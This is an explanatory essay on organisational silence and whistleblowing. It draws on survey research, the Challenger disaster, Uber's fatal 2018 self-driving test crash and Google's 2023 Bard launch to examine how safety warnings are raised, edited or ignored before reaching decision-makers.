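Even employees who answer questions about their work may hold something back. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, reports on a management consulting firm where staff filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated a theme favourably and then raised a substantive concern about it. Employees also softened their concerns and deflected accountability. A company that relies on ratings could miss these concerns.

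### Speaking up in the cockpit

Aviation has tried harder than most industries to get junior staff to speak up. Since the early 1980s, airlines have trained crews in crew resource management, which teaches them to share information and question each other. For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew members. Respondents said they had stayed silent in half the episodes in which they could have spoken up, mainly because of fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and operational pressure.

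Among airline crews, first officers and pursers were silent most often. A first officer flies under the captain's command, and a purser leads the cabin crew, so neither has the lowest rank. Both can take a warning to the captain, much as a team lead can take one to a product manager. If companies resemble airlines in this respect, training junior engineers to speak up will not be enough, because their managers may keep quiet.

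Silence about safety seems to be less common in cockpits. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents, with 14,128 turns of conversation. Crew members had voiced a safety concern in all but two of the accidents. Past research, mostly on imagined or simulated hazards, had suggested that people raise about 44% of their concerns.

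The two aviation studies measured different things. Bienefeld and Grote asked individuals about every occasion they remembered, while Noort and colleagues looked for at least one person speaking up during an accident. People in immediate danger also have a strong reason to speak. Still, the recordings are good evidence that a warning alone does not prevent an accident, and Noort and colleagues argue for paying more attention to whether other people listen to the warning or dismiss it. They found that both speaking up and listening changed during the years when crew training spread, but only where people were less accepting of inequalities of power.

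The recordings cannot show how often speaking up works, because Noort and colleagues left out normal flights and close calls. Their data therefore excludes any flight that a first officer's warning saved.

### Who reports wrongdoing, and at what cost

Telling an outsider is riskier than telling a boss, and much of the evidence about its consequences comes from corporate fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. In a 2007 draft, they credited employees with exposing 19% of the cases, more than industry regulators (16%), the media (14%), auditors (14%) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (6%).

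In the version published in 2010, Dyck and colleagues reported that in 82% of cases where the employee's name was public, the employee alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress, or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Financial rewards may have offset some of the risk. In healthcare, where an employee who exposes fraud against the US government can claim part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In their 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that such rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

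Well-known whistleblowers are not a fair sample of employees who report problems, so the 82% figure does not mean that most people who report a problem at work suffer for it. An employee whose manager quietly fixes the problem has no reason to sue or call a journalist. Suppose 1,000 employees report something and 100 of them suffer retaliation. If half of those 100 become publicly known, but only 5% of the other 900 do, the public learns of 50 people who suffered retaliation and 45 who did not. Retaliation would then appear in 53% of the known cases but only 10% of all cases.

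Surveys can reach people who reported quietly. In *GBES 2023* (2023), a global survey by the US nonprofit Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), 46% of employees who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation for it. This is lower than 82% but still very high. The survey measured perceived retaliation, so it may overcount or undercount. Someone may blame a deserved poor appraisal on an earlier complaint, or never find out that they were denied a promotion because of one.

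Half of employees who witness misconduct do not report it, according to Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies. Ethisphere sells services to ethics departments, and companies that collect such data may well treat complaints better than average. In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans commissioned by the law firm Outten & Golden, a third of workers feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct (*National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point*, 2026).

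Silence and retaliation seem to persist at senior levels. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said they had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Forty per cent of board members had experienced or witnessed retaliation after a report, compared with 16% of employees. Directors probably see more misconduct, which would raise both of their figures. But the results suggest that a warning can still be held back or lead to retaliation after it reaches the top of a company.

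### Whether AI staff trust their reporting channels

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, in which 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity, the company shares that make up much of the pay at some AI firms.

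The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey asked about concerns over capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it would count someone who had kept quiet even once about an inflated benchmark score. By that measure, 85% of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had also been silent, and none of them were chosen for working in AI. The survey therefore gives little reason to think AI staff are more fearful than other professionals. The fear of losing equity is more specific to the industry, because an employee who leaves before their shares vest can lose a large sum without any formal punishment.

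The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, asked current and former staff more directly about reporting channels. Many of those it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system, according to its 2025 campaign post *Call on AI companies*. One interviewee found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which resembles the fears that Milliken and colleagues recorded in other industries. AIWI gave no counts, and it was campaigning for companies to publish their policies. Of the six companies it assessed, only OpenAI had done so at the time.

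Employees may distrust reporting channels even where several exist. In answers to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), AI companies listed legal and human resources departments and direct disclosure to authorities, and some also listed managers, board members or independent outside parties. Who receives a complaint matters more than the number of channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the complaint led to a dispute. An employee could reasonably hesitate to use them, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) linked the dismissals to the researchers' contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI attributed them to mishandled information.

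Better figures may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking up, and which channels they would use. Anonymity makes it hard to confirm that respondents work at these companies, so AIWI includes questions about small details that only insiders are likely to know. Some AI staff probably distrust their reporting channels, but nobody can yet say what share do.

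### Challenger and the reversal of engineers' advice

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA managers in a teleconference that they feared cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch over their engineers' objections.

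The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. The warning stopped two levels below the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch, so they did not know about the original advice or that the engineers still objected.

Hot gas first eroded an O-ring on the second space shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers and managers studied the damage, decided that enough of a safety margin remained, and kept flying. Each safe return made it easier to accept the next instance of damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, and she rejected the common view that managers had broken the rules and knowingly risked lives. The engineers had taken part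 in those decisions, so on the night before the Challenger launch they were arguing against a risk they had helped to approve.

Their data were also less persuasive than they could have been. Some of the flights with damaged O-rings had launched in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The link with cold became clear only when the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above.

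### Remembering the warnings that came true

Accounts of ignored warnings have the same weakness as the engineers' data, because they start from disasters. Investigators search the records after a failure and often find that someone had predicted it, but hardly anyone searches the records of launches that went well for predictions of catastrophe.

Suppose a company releases 1,000 products, of which ten cause serious harm. Its reviewers object to nine of those ten, and also to 20% of the other 990, or 198. Managers therefore receive 207 warnings, of which only nine, or about 4%, are correct. An investigator who studies only the ten failures finds that managers ignored a correct warning in nine of them, which looks like recklessness because the 198 false alarms are left out.

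This does not mean managers were right to ignore the warnings. If checking a warning takes two days of work and the harm would be severe, a company should check all 207. A fair judgment of a past decision therefore depends on what managers knew at the time and how much work it would have taken to find out more, rather than on whether the warning proved correct.

An inquiry can avoid some of this problem by examining how an organisation handles concerns in general. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Congress required an expert panel to review the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. In its final report of February 2024, it described a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Some employees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would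 let them speak openly without retaliation.

The panel paid particular attention to the Boeing employees who check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. It found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising how it managed these employees, but that a manager could still affect an employee's salary or place in the order of furloughs. This does not prove that managers interfered or retaliated, and the panel had no similar study of another manufacturer for comparison. Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had more work to do.

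### How far the findings apply to software teams

Fear of a bad label and the belief that speaking up is pointless are probably as common in software as elsewhere. Researchers have found both in several industries, and the developers and privacy engineers in the earlier interviews described similar pressures. The Boeing panel's point about salaries should also apply to privacy reviewers who report to a product's manager. Normalisation of deviance is a plausible danger for any team that ships a product with a known fault, sees no complaints, and ships the next version with a slightly worse one. However, the evidence for it comes mainly from a detailed study of one space programme.

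The cockpit recordings probably apply least to AI companies, because a first officer would die in a crash along with the captain, while an engineer who finds a leak of personal data is rarely among the people it would harm. AI staff are therefore probably less likely to speak up than crews in an emergency. They also have more time and can often fix a product after release, so a manager's decision to ship with a known fault is more defensible than a decision to launch a shuttle with one. But the chance to fix a product later doesn't justify shipping it if the first failure could do irreversible harm, as when a stranger reads someone's home address or when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

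The research on fraud only partly applies to AI products. Fraud is illegal, and people who expose it are sometimes legally entitled to a reward. An AI product can be dangerous without breaking any law, so an engineer who reports it may get no reward and have no clear legal claim if the company retaliates. But engineers with rare skills may find another job more easily than an accountant whom the industry regards as disloyal, unless their fear of being blacklisted is justified.

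## Uber's self-driving test cars, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. CityLab (2019) called it the first recorded case of an autonomous vehicle killing a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

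Uber's managers had to decide whether the car was safe enough to use among the public, even though they were testing it rather than launching a product. The case is unusually well documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined how Uber ran its tests as well as why the car failed to stop.

### The last six seconds

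According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then classified her as several different things, but never as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
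|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
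| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it never identified her as walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Yet the people who trained Uber's operators knew about this hazard and taught them to watch for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

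The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. The car travelled about 60 feet in that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown instead. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

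The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber's engineers worked with Volvo to solve both compatibility problems.

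These decisions left the operator as the last safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make recording easier and assigned both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) pointed out that Cruise, the self-driving affiliate of General Motors, used two operators. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to pay attention.

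### Who was responsible for safety

The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no operational safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was responsible for both running the test cars and judging whether it was safe to run them. This meant there was no separate safety reviewer, even a subordinate one, who could disagree with the head of operations.

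According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the unit had a technical system safety team, and Uber's ride-hailing business had its own safety team. Otherwise the unit relied on Uber's company values, which included "We value ideas over hierarchy". That value may encourage employees to raise concerns, but it does not specify who must address them. Uber's head of system safety belonged to the group that gathered these facts, so they do not come only from critics.

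In Tempe, 16 supervisors oversaw 254 operators. Cameras filmed the operators at work, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Its disciplinary rules called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a test car, but Uber dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest.

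Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record, and had earned a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. A television show streamed on her account for the whole trip. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

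### What the Board concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and supervise the software because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It also listed three failings by Uber's self-driving unit that contributed to the crash: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine closely because it rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to the unit's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle tests.

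The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. But it also described people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the conclusion about Vasquez contradicts the rest of the analysis. The objection is partly right. If inattention is a typical result of the job, an employer that gives the job to one person and rarely checks on them bears much of the responsibility. But streaming a show deliberately breaks the rules, which is worse than letting one's attention drift. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the organisation, calling the failings of both the car and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

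### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations group, sent an 890-word email about safety to seven executives and lawyers. They included Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. The Information published the email that December.

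Miller also wrote that the cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles" and that operators had to take control every one to three miles, Smart Cities Dive reported. He said Uber had not promptly investigated some incidents, including one in which a car drove on a sidewalk. He considered the operators poorly trained and said they were rarely fired for infractions, according to Gizmodo. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed, among other changes, putting a second operator back in each car.

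Uber's records partly support Miller. Half of the operators it caught breaking the phone policy kept their jobs, which fits his complaint about discipline. His claim that accidents happened "nearly every other day" is harder to confirm. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have included minor damage or accidents during manual driving, or Uber's records may have been incomplete.

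Miller left for another job within days. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* repeats a Daily Mail report that none of the recipients replied to him, but this is weak evidence, especially since The Week gives the wrong month for the email. The tests continued until the crash. According to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018), Uber discussed the email in its review after the crash. When the email became public, Uber said its team was focused on returning to the road safely.

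Others who had worked on the tests also claimed they had expected a crash. *Former Uber Backup Driver* (2018), an interview with a former operator, Kelley, has the headline "We Saw This Coming". Miller's email is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone died.

### Whether acting on the email would have prevented the crash

Miller's written warning about a risk reached the head of the unit, but it had changed nothing by the time of the crash. Suspending the tests would certainly have prevented this death. Uber showed it could do so quickly when it stopped all its road tests the day after the crash.

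Adding a second operator would probably have prevented it too. Vasquez would have found it much harder to stream a show for a whole trip with a colleague beside her, and an attentive driver had time to brake, even if the colleague was looking at a screen when Herzberg stepped into the road. Uber may have had enough staff for this. Three of Tempe's ten shift teams were scheduled at the time of the crash, which would be about 76 operators for 40 cars if the teams were of equal size.

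Five days gave executives little time to investigate a broad complaint and reorganise the tests. Miller's published criticisms also concerned a general pattern of accidents and bad conduct, and did not cover the delayed braking or the software's failure to expect jaywalkers. It would be unfair to blame the recipients for not foreseeing this crash. But they could have kept the cars off the road for a few days while someone checked Miller's claims about operators against a sample of the recordings. Because a collision could kill a pedestrian, that pause would have been reasonable even if Miller had turned out to be wrong.

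The decision to remove the second operator is easier to criticise. Uber made it about five months before the crash, with plenty of time to consider the consequences, but had no dedicated safety manager to assess them.

### What Uber changed

Uber carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one, led by the law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. It then created a separate safety department and moved the operational safety and training teams there from the operations department. A new head of operational safety reported to the head of safety and led a team independent of the people who developed and tested the cars. The head of operations no longer had to oversee the safety of their own tests.

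Uber also set up an anonymous reporting system, which employees were already using by November 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). Any employee could report a concern and request a suspension of testing. This was a clearer route than an email to seven executives and lawyers, but employees still could not block testing themselves. A six-member outside board, announced in October 2019, also had an advisory role, according to VentureBeat (2019).

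Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and changed the software to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

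Uber was also building a *safety management system*, a set of organisation-wide procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. It expected to finish by 2024. The NTSB judged that the plan and the new oversight of operators only began to address the problems. In December 2020, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, so the new structure was never tested by a large expansion under Uber.

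### Why the operator took the blame

An Arizona prosecutor decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and charged nobody else over the death. Hawkins reports in *Uber driver in first-ever deadly self-driving crash pleads guilty* that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

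Longreads (2022), introducing Lauren Smiley's Wired feature on the case, wrote that powerful interests had shaped Vasquez's fate. They may have, but the outcome could have happened without anyone planning it. Vasquez broke a clear rule, and Uber's camera and the streaming records provided evidence of it. Arizona law also prohibits drivers from watching video. Uber's decisions were much harder to prosecute because there were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and switching off Volvo's emergency braking did not violate any vehicle safety standard.

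Responsibility at Uber was also spread across many people. Some designed the braking delay, others removed the second operator, and supervisors left recordings unwatched. The tests were safe only if the operator stayed alert enough to make up for all this, so when the car failed, Vasquez's failure to do so was the most immediate and visible cause. The NTSB described the wider causes, but it does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A dedicated safety manager might have prevented the crash. If not, investigators would at least have had someone senior to Vasquez whose main job was to prevent it.

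## Google's release of Bard, 2023

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed the company's AI products recommended against releasing its new chatbot, Bard. Their director removed that recommendation from their assessment, according to people familiar with the review. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Employees who report a concern through their managers depend on them to pass it on, and a manager may shorten, correct or soften it. At Uber, by contrast, Robbie Miller sent his warning directly to executives who could act on it.

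Most of the public evidence comes from two news reports of April 2023. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of a New York Times article, draws on accounts from 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg article, draws on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. Reporters for both articles also saw internal documents, but the Times' account of the removed recommendation relies on two people.

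### The chatbots Google held back

Google had working chatbots well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, three people told the Times. It also held back LaMDA, a later language model built for conversation. Google's concerns about LaMDA included safety, accuracy and the lack of sources for its answers, according to Search Engine Land's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Google's caution was also partly commercial, because a chatbot that condensed many websites into one paragraph would send fewer readers to news publishers, with whom Google was already quarrelling.

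In February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard as an "experimental conversational A.I. service". Fortune (2023) reported that Bard ran on LaMDA, which Google had previously withheld.

ChatGPT had increased the pressure on Google to release a chatbot, but the concerns about the technology had changed much less. The Responsible Innovation team, which checked Google's products against its AI principles, had already documented that chatbots could state falsehoods, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the Times, reported that Google's leaders had declared a "code red" by December 2022 and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing harms.

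Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard for release. Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, attended the meeting. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she recalled Walker's message as "This is the company priority" and "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

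A rival's launch can be a legitimate reason to reconsider, because withholding a similar chatbot prevents less harm once the public can use ChatGPT. Anthropic's policy now expresses wariness of this "marginal risk" argument. Google also said it had limited Bard's first release and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content. The two reviewers knew about these safeguards and still thought Bard was not ready.

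Microsoft was under similar pressure. About ten months before the Bard review, ethicists and other employees there had warned in writing that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later. In mid-March the company laid off the remaining members of one of its main ethics teams, though its responsible-AI chief, Natasha Crampton, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. One unusually compliant director therefore can't explain the pressure on Google's reviewers.

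### A lower standard for an "experiment"

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories. At a team meeting in December 2022, Gennai said that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but she suggested that for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, a product might need only "80, 85 percent, or something", rather than 99%.

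It is unclear how Google calculated these scores. If a score was the share of test cases that a product passed, lowering the requirement from 99% to between 80% and 85% would allow 15 to 20 times as many failures.

Employees who tried Bard shortly before its release found many faults. One called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". A third asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would lead to a crash. A fourth said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

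These comments show that Bard's faults were widely known inside Google, but not how often they occurred. Testers are more likely to post absurd answers than ordinary correct ones, and there is no published error rate. Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Calling Bard an experiment was partly reasonable, because a limited launch reaches fewer people and a disclaimer may prompt some of them to check its answers. But the label also reduced the reviewers' role. Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. They could list dangers but not recommend against the launch, which gave them less influence than an ordinary advisory role would.

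### What happened to the assessment

The people who spoke to reporters and Gennai herself gave different accounts of what she did with the reviewers' work.

| | People familiar with the review | Gennai |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation to block Bard | She took it out | Reviewers should not have ruled on an experiment |
| The risks | She played down their severity | She "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks |
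| The decision | She overruled the assessment | Senior leaders in product, research and business made it |

Parts of both accounts could be true, since a director can add several risks to a list while describing each as less serious. In her published replies, Gennai explained why she thought a recommendation was out of place but did not deny removing one. She disputed having made the decision alone, telling Bloomberg she had "escalated the resulting analysis" to the senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

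Directors have good reasons to edit reviewers' findings. Reviewers can misread a test or repeat a danger that engineers have already fixed, and an executive with twenty launches to consider needs a summary. But an edit can in effect decide whether a product launches, even when the executive weighs the risks carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive values launching now instead of three months later at 10, and reviewers see a 20% chance of a harm rated at 100. The expected harm is 20, so the executive waits. If a director changes the 20% to 5%, the expected harm falls to 5 and the executive launches. Google's leaders may have used nothing like this calculation.

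If the executive instead values an immediate launch at 30, the product ships with either estimate. That may be closer to what happened with Bard, since Pichai wanted a release and Walker had told senior staff to fast-track AI projects. Keeping the reviewers' original wording might well not have changed the decision, but the executives would have had to reject a plain recommendation from the staff responsible for assessing the risk.

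Gennai was in a similar position to the pursers and first officers who kept quiet most often in the airline survey. Staff below her wanted to stop the launch, and executives above her wanted it to go ahead. Others at Google also had reasons to be careful. More than a dozen current and former employees described the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as a turning point. They had led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed them out in December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, called the period "a scary time" for those who stayed.

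Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, used mathematical arguments to show that the largest models posed unusual privacy risks, because their developers had probably trained them on private data. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes to his paper, so he released it through his university instead. An executive presentation later warned of similar privacy violations, according to the Times. Google's leaders could hear about a danger even though the company had resisted the publication of research on it.

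### The argument for letting executives decide

Besides the harms that reviewers look for, executives have to consider who would benefit, what engineers can learn only from real users, and what happens if a less careful competitor takes the market. If Google had waited for a chatbot that never stated a falsehood, it would have released nothing for years, and people would have used ChatGPT instead. Shareholders and regulators can also hold a chief executive responsible for the result more easily than they can hold two reviewers responsible.

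Reviewers also make mistakes. The caution that kept Meena and LaMDA out of public use also made it hard for Google's engineers to access its most advanced models. Some began new ideas by experimenting with other companies' AI. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg he saw positive changes from the code red.

Later events support much of this argument. Quartz reported that two years after the launch, Google's Gemini models, which had replaced LaMDA, were among the top-ranked on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The employee who called Bard "worse than useless" was wrong about how the product would develop. No widely reported plane crash or diving death resulted from Bard's advice, although such a harm would be hard to trace to a chatbot.

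The reviewers, however, had made the narrower claim that Bard was not ready, and they had good evidence for it. Bard had already made a factual error in Google's own promotional video, an error that the AI Incident Database lists among AI failures. In 2024, Google paused image generation in Gemini, Bard's successor, after the feature produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. The fault concerned fairness, the category in which Gennai had said a lower score might be enough, but there is no evidence that the lower standard caused it. Google could switch the feature off quickly, which supports the executives' view that the company can deal with some faults after a launch.

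The case for hurrying looks weaker. Schillace had written that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that its lead is sometimes only weeks. Google released Bard almost four months after ChatGPT and about six weeks after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, yet it caught up. Another month or two of work on Bard would probably not have ruined the company. Waiting also had some value because Google could watch its competitors' mistakes. Microsoft had to put new limits on its chatbot in February 2023 after users reported inaccurate and sometimes unhinged answers. Pixel Envy's *Google’s Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence* quotes The Wall Street Journal's judgement at the time that Google's slower approach "could prove to be prudent".

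Executives are also probably held less accountable for harm than for delay. Google was under pressure after delays and the departure of talented staff when it reorganised its AI leadership in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Pichai, who had pushed for Bard's release, was still chief executive. Leaders who expect more trouble for a late launch than for a flawed one will tend to accept too much risk, even if they are best placed to judge it.

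So executives should usually decide whether to launch products like Bard, whose early faults they can limit and correct. But this argument depends on their knowing what they are deciding. An executive who reads "two reviewers recommend blocking this release" and launches anyway has made a decision they were entitled to make, perhaps a bad one, and the board can ask why. If a manager has removed that sentence, the executive may accept a risk without knowing how serious the reviewers thought it was, and there is no decision to overrule them for the board to examine.

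The leaders who approved Bard almost certainly knew that it made things up, since so many employees had read the complaints and Gennai said she sent the leaders a list of risks. But they may not have known that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch. A company could easily prevent this by attaching the reviewers' original assessment to the director's summary. The director could still disagree with the reviewers, but executives would see the disagreement.

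### Google's release process in 2026

Google broke up the Responsible Innovation team less than a year after Bard's release. The team had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, according to Best of AI, summarising a Wired article. Gennai left in January 2024, and Google moved 90% of the team to its trust and safety group, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form. In April 2024, Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future* that other responsible-AI staff were moving from the research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built".

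Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum now approves the release of new models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Applications built on those models go through central expert risk reviews and separate launch forums. A council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board advises on the long-term risks of more general AI. This process is more formal than it was in 2023, when two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside the cloud business and a few sensitive areas. But in describing the Launch Review forum, Google does not name its members or explain what happens when a reviewer objects.

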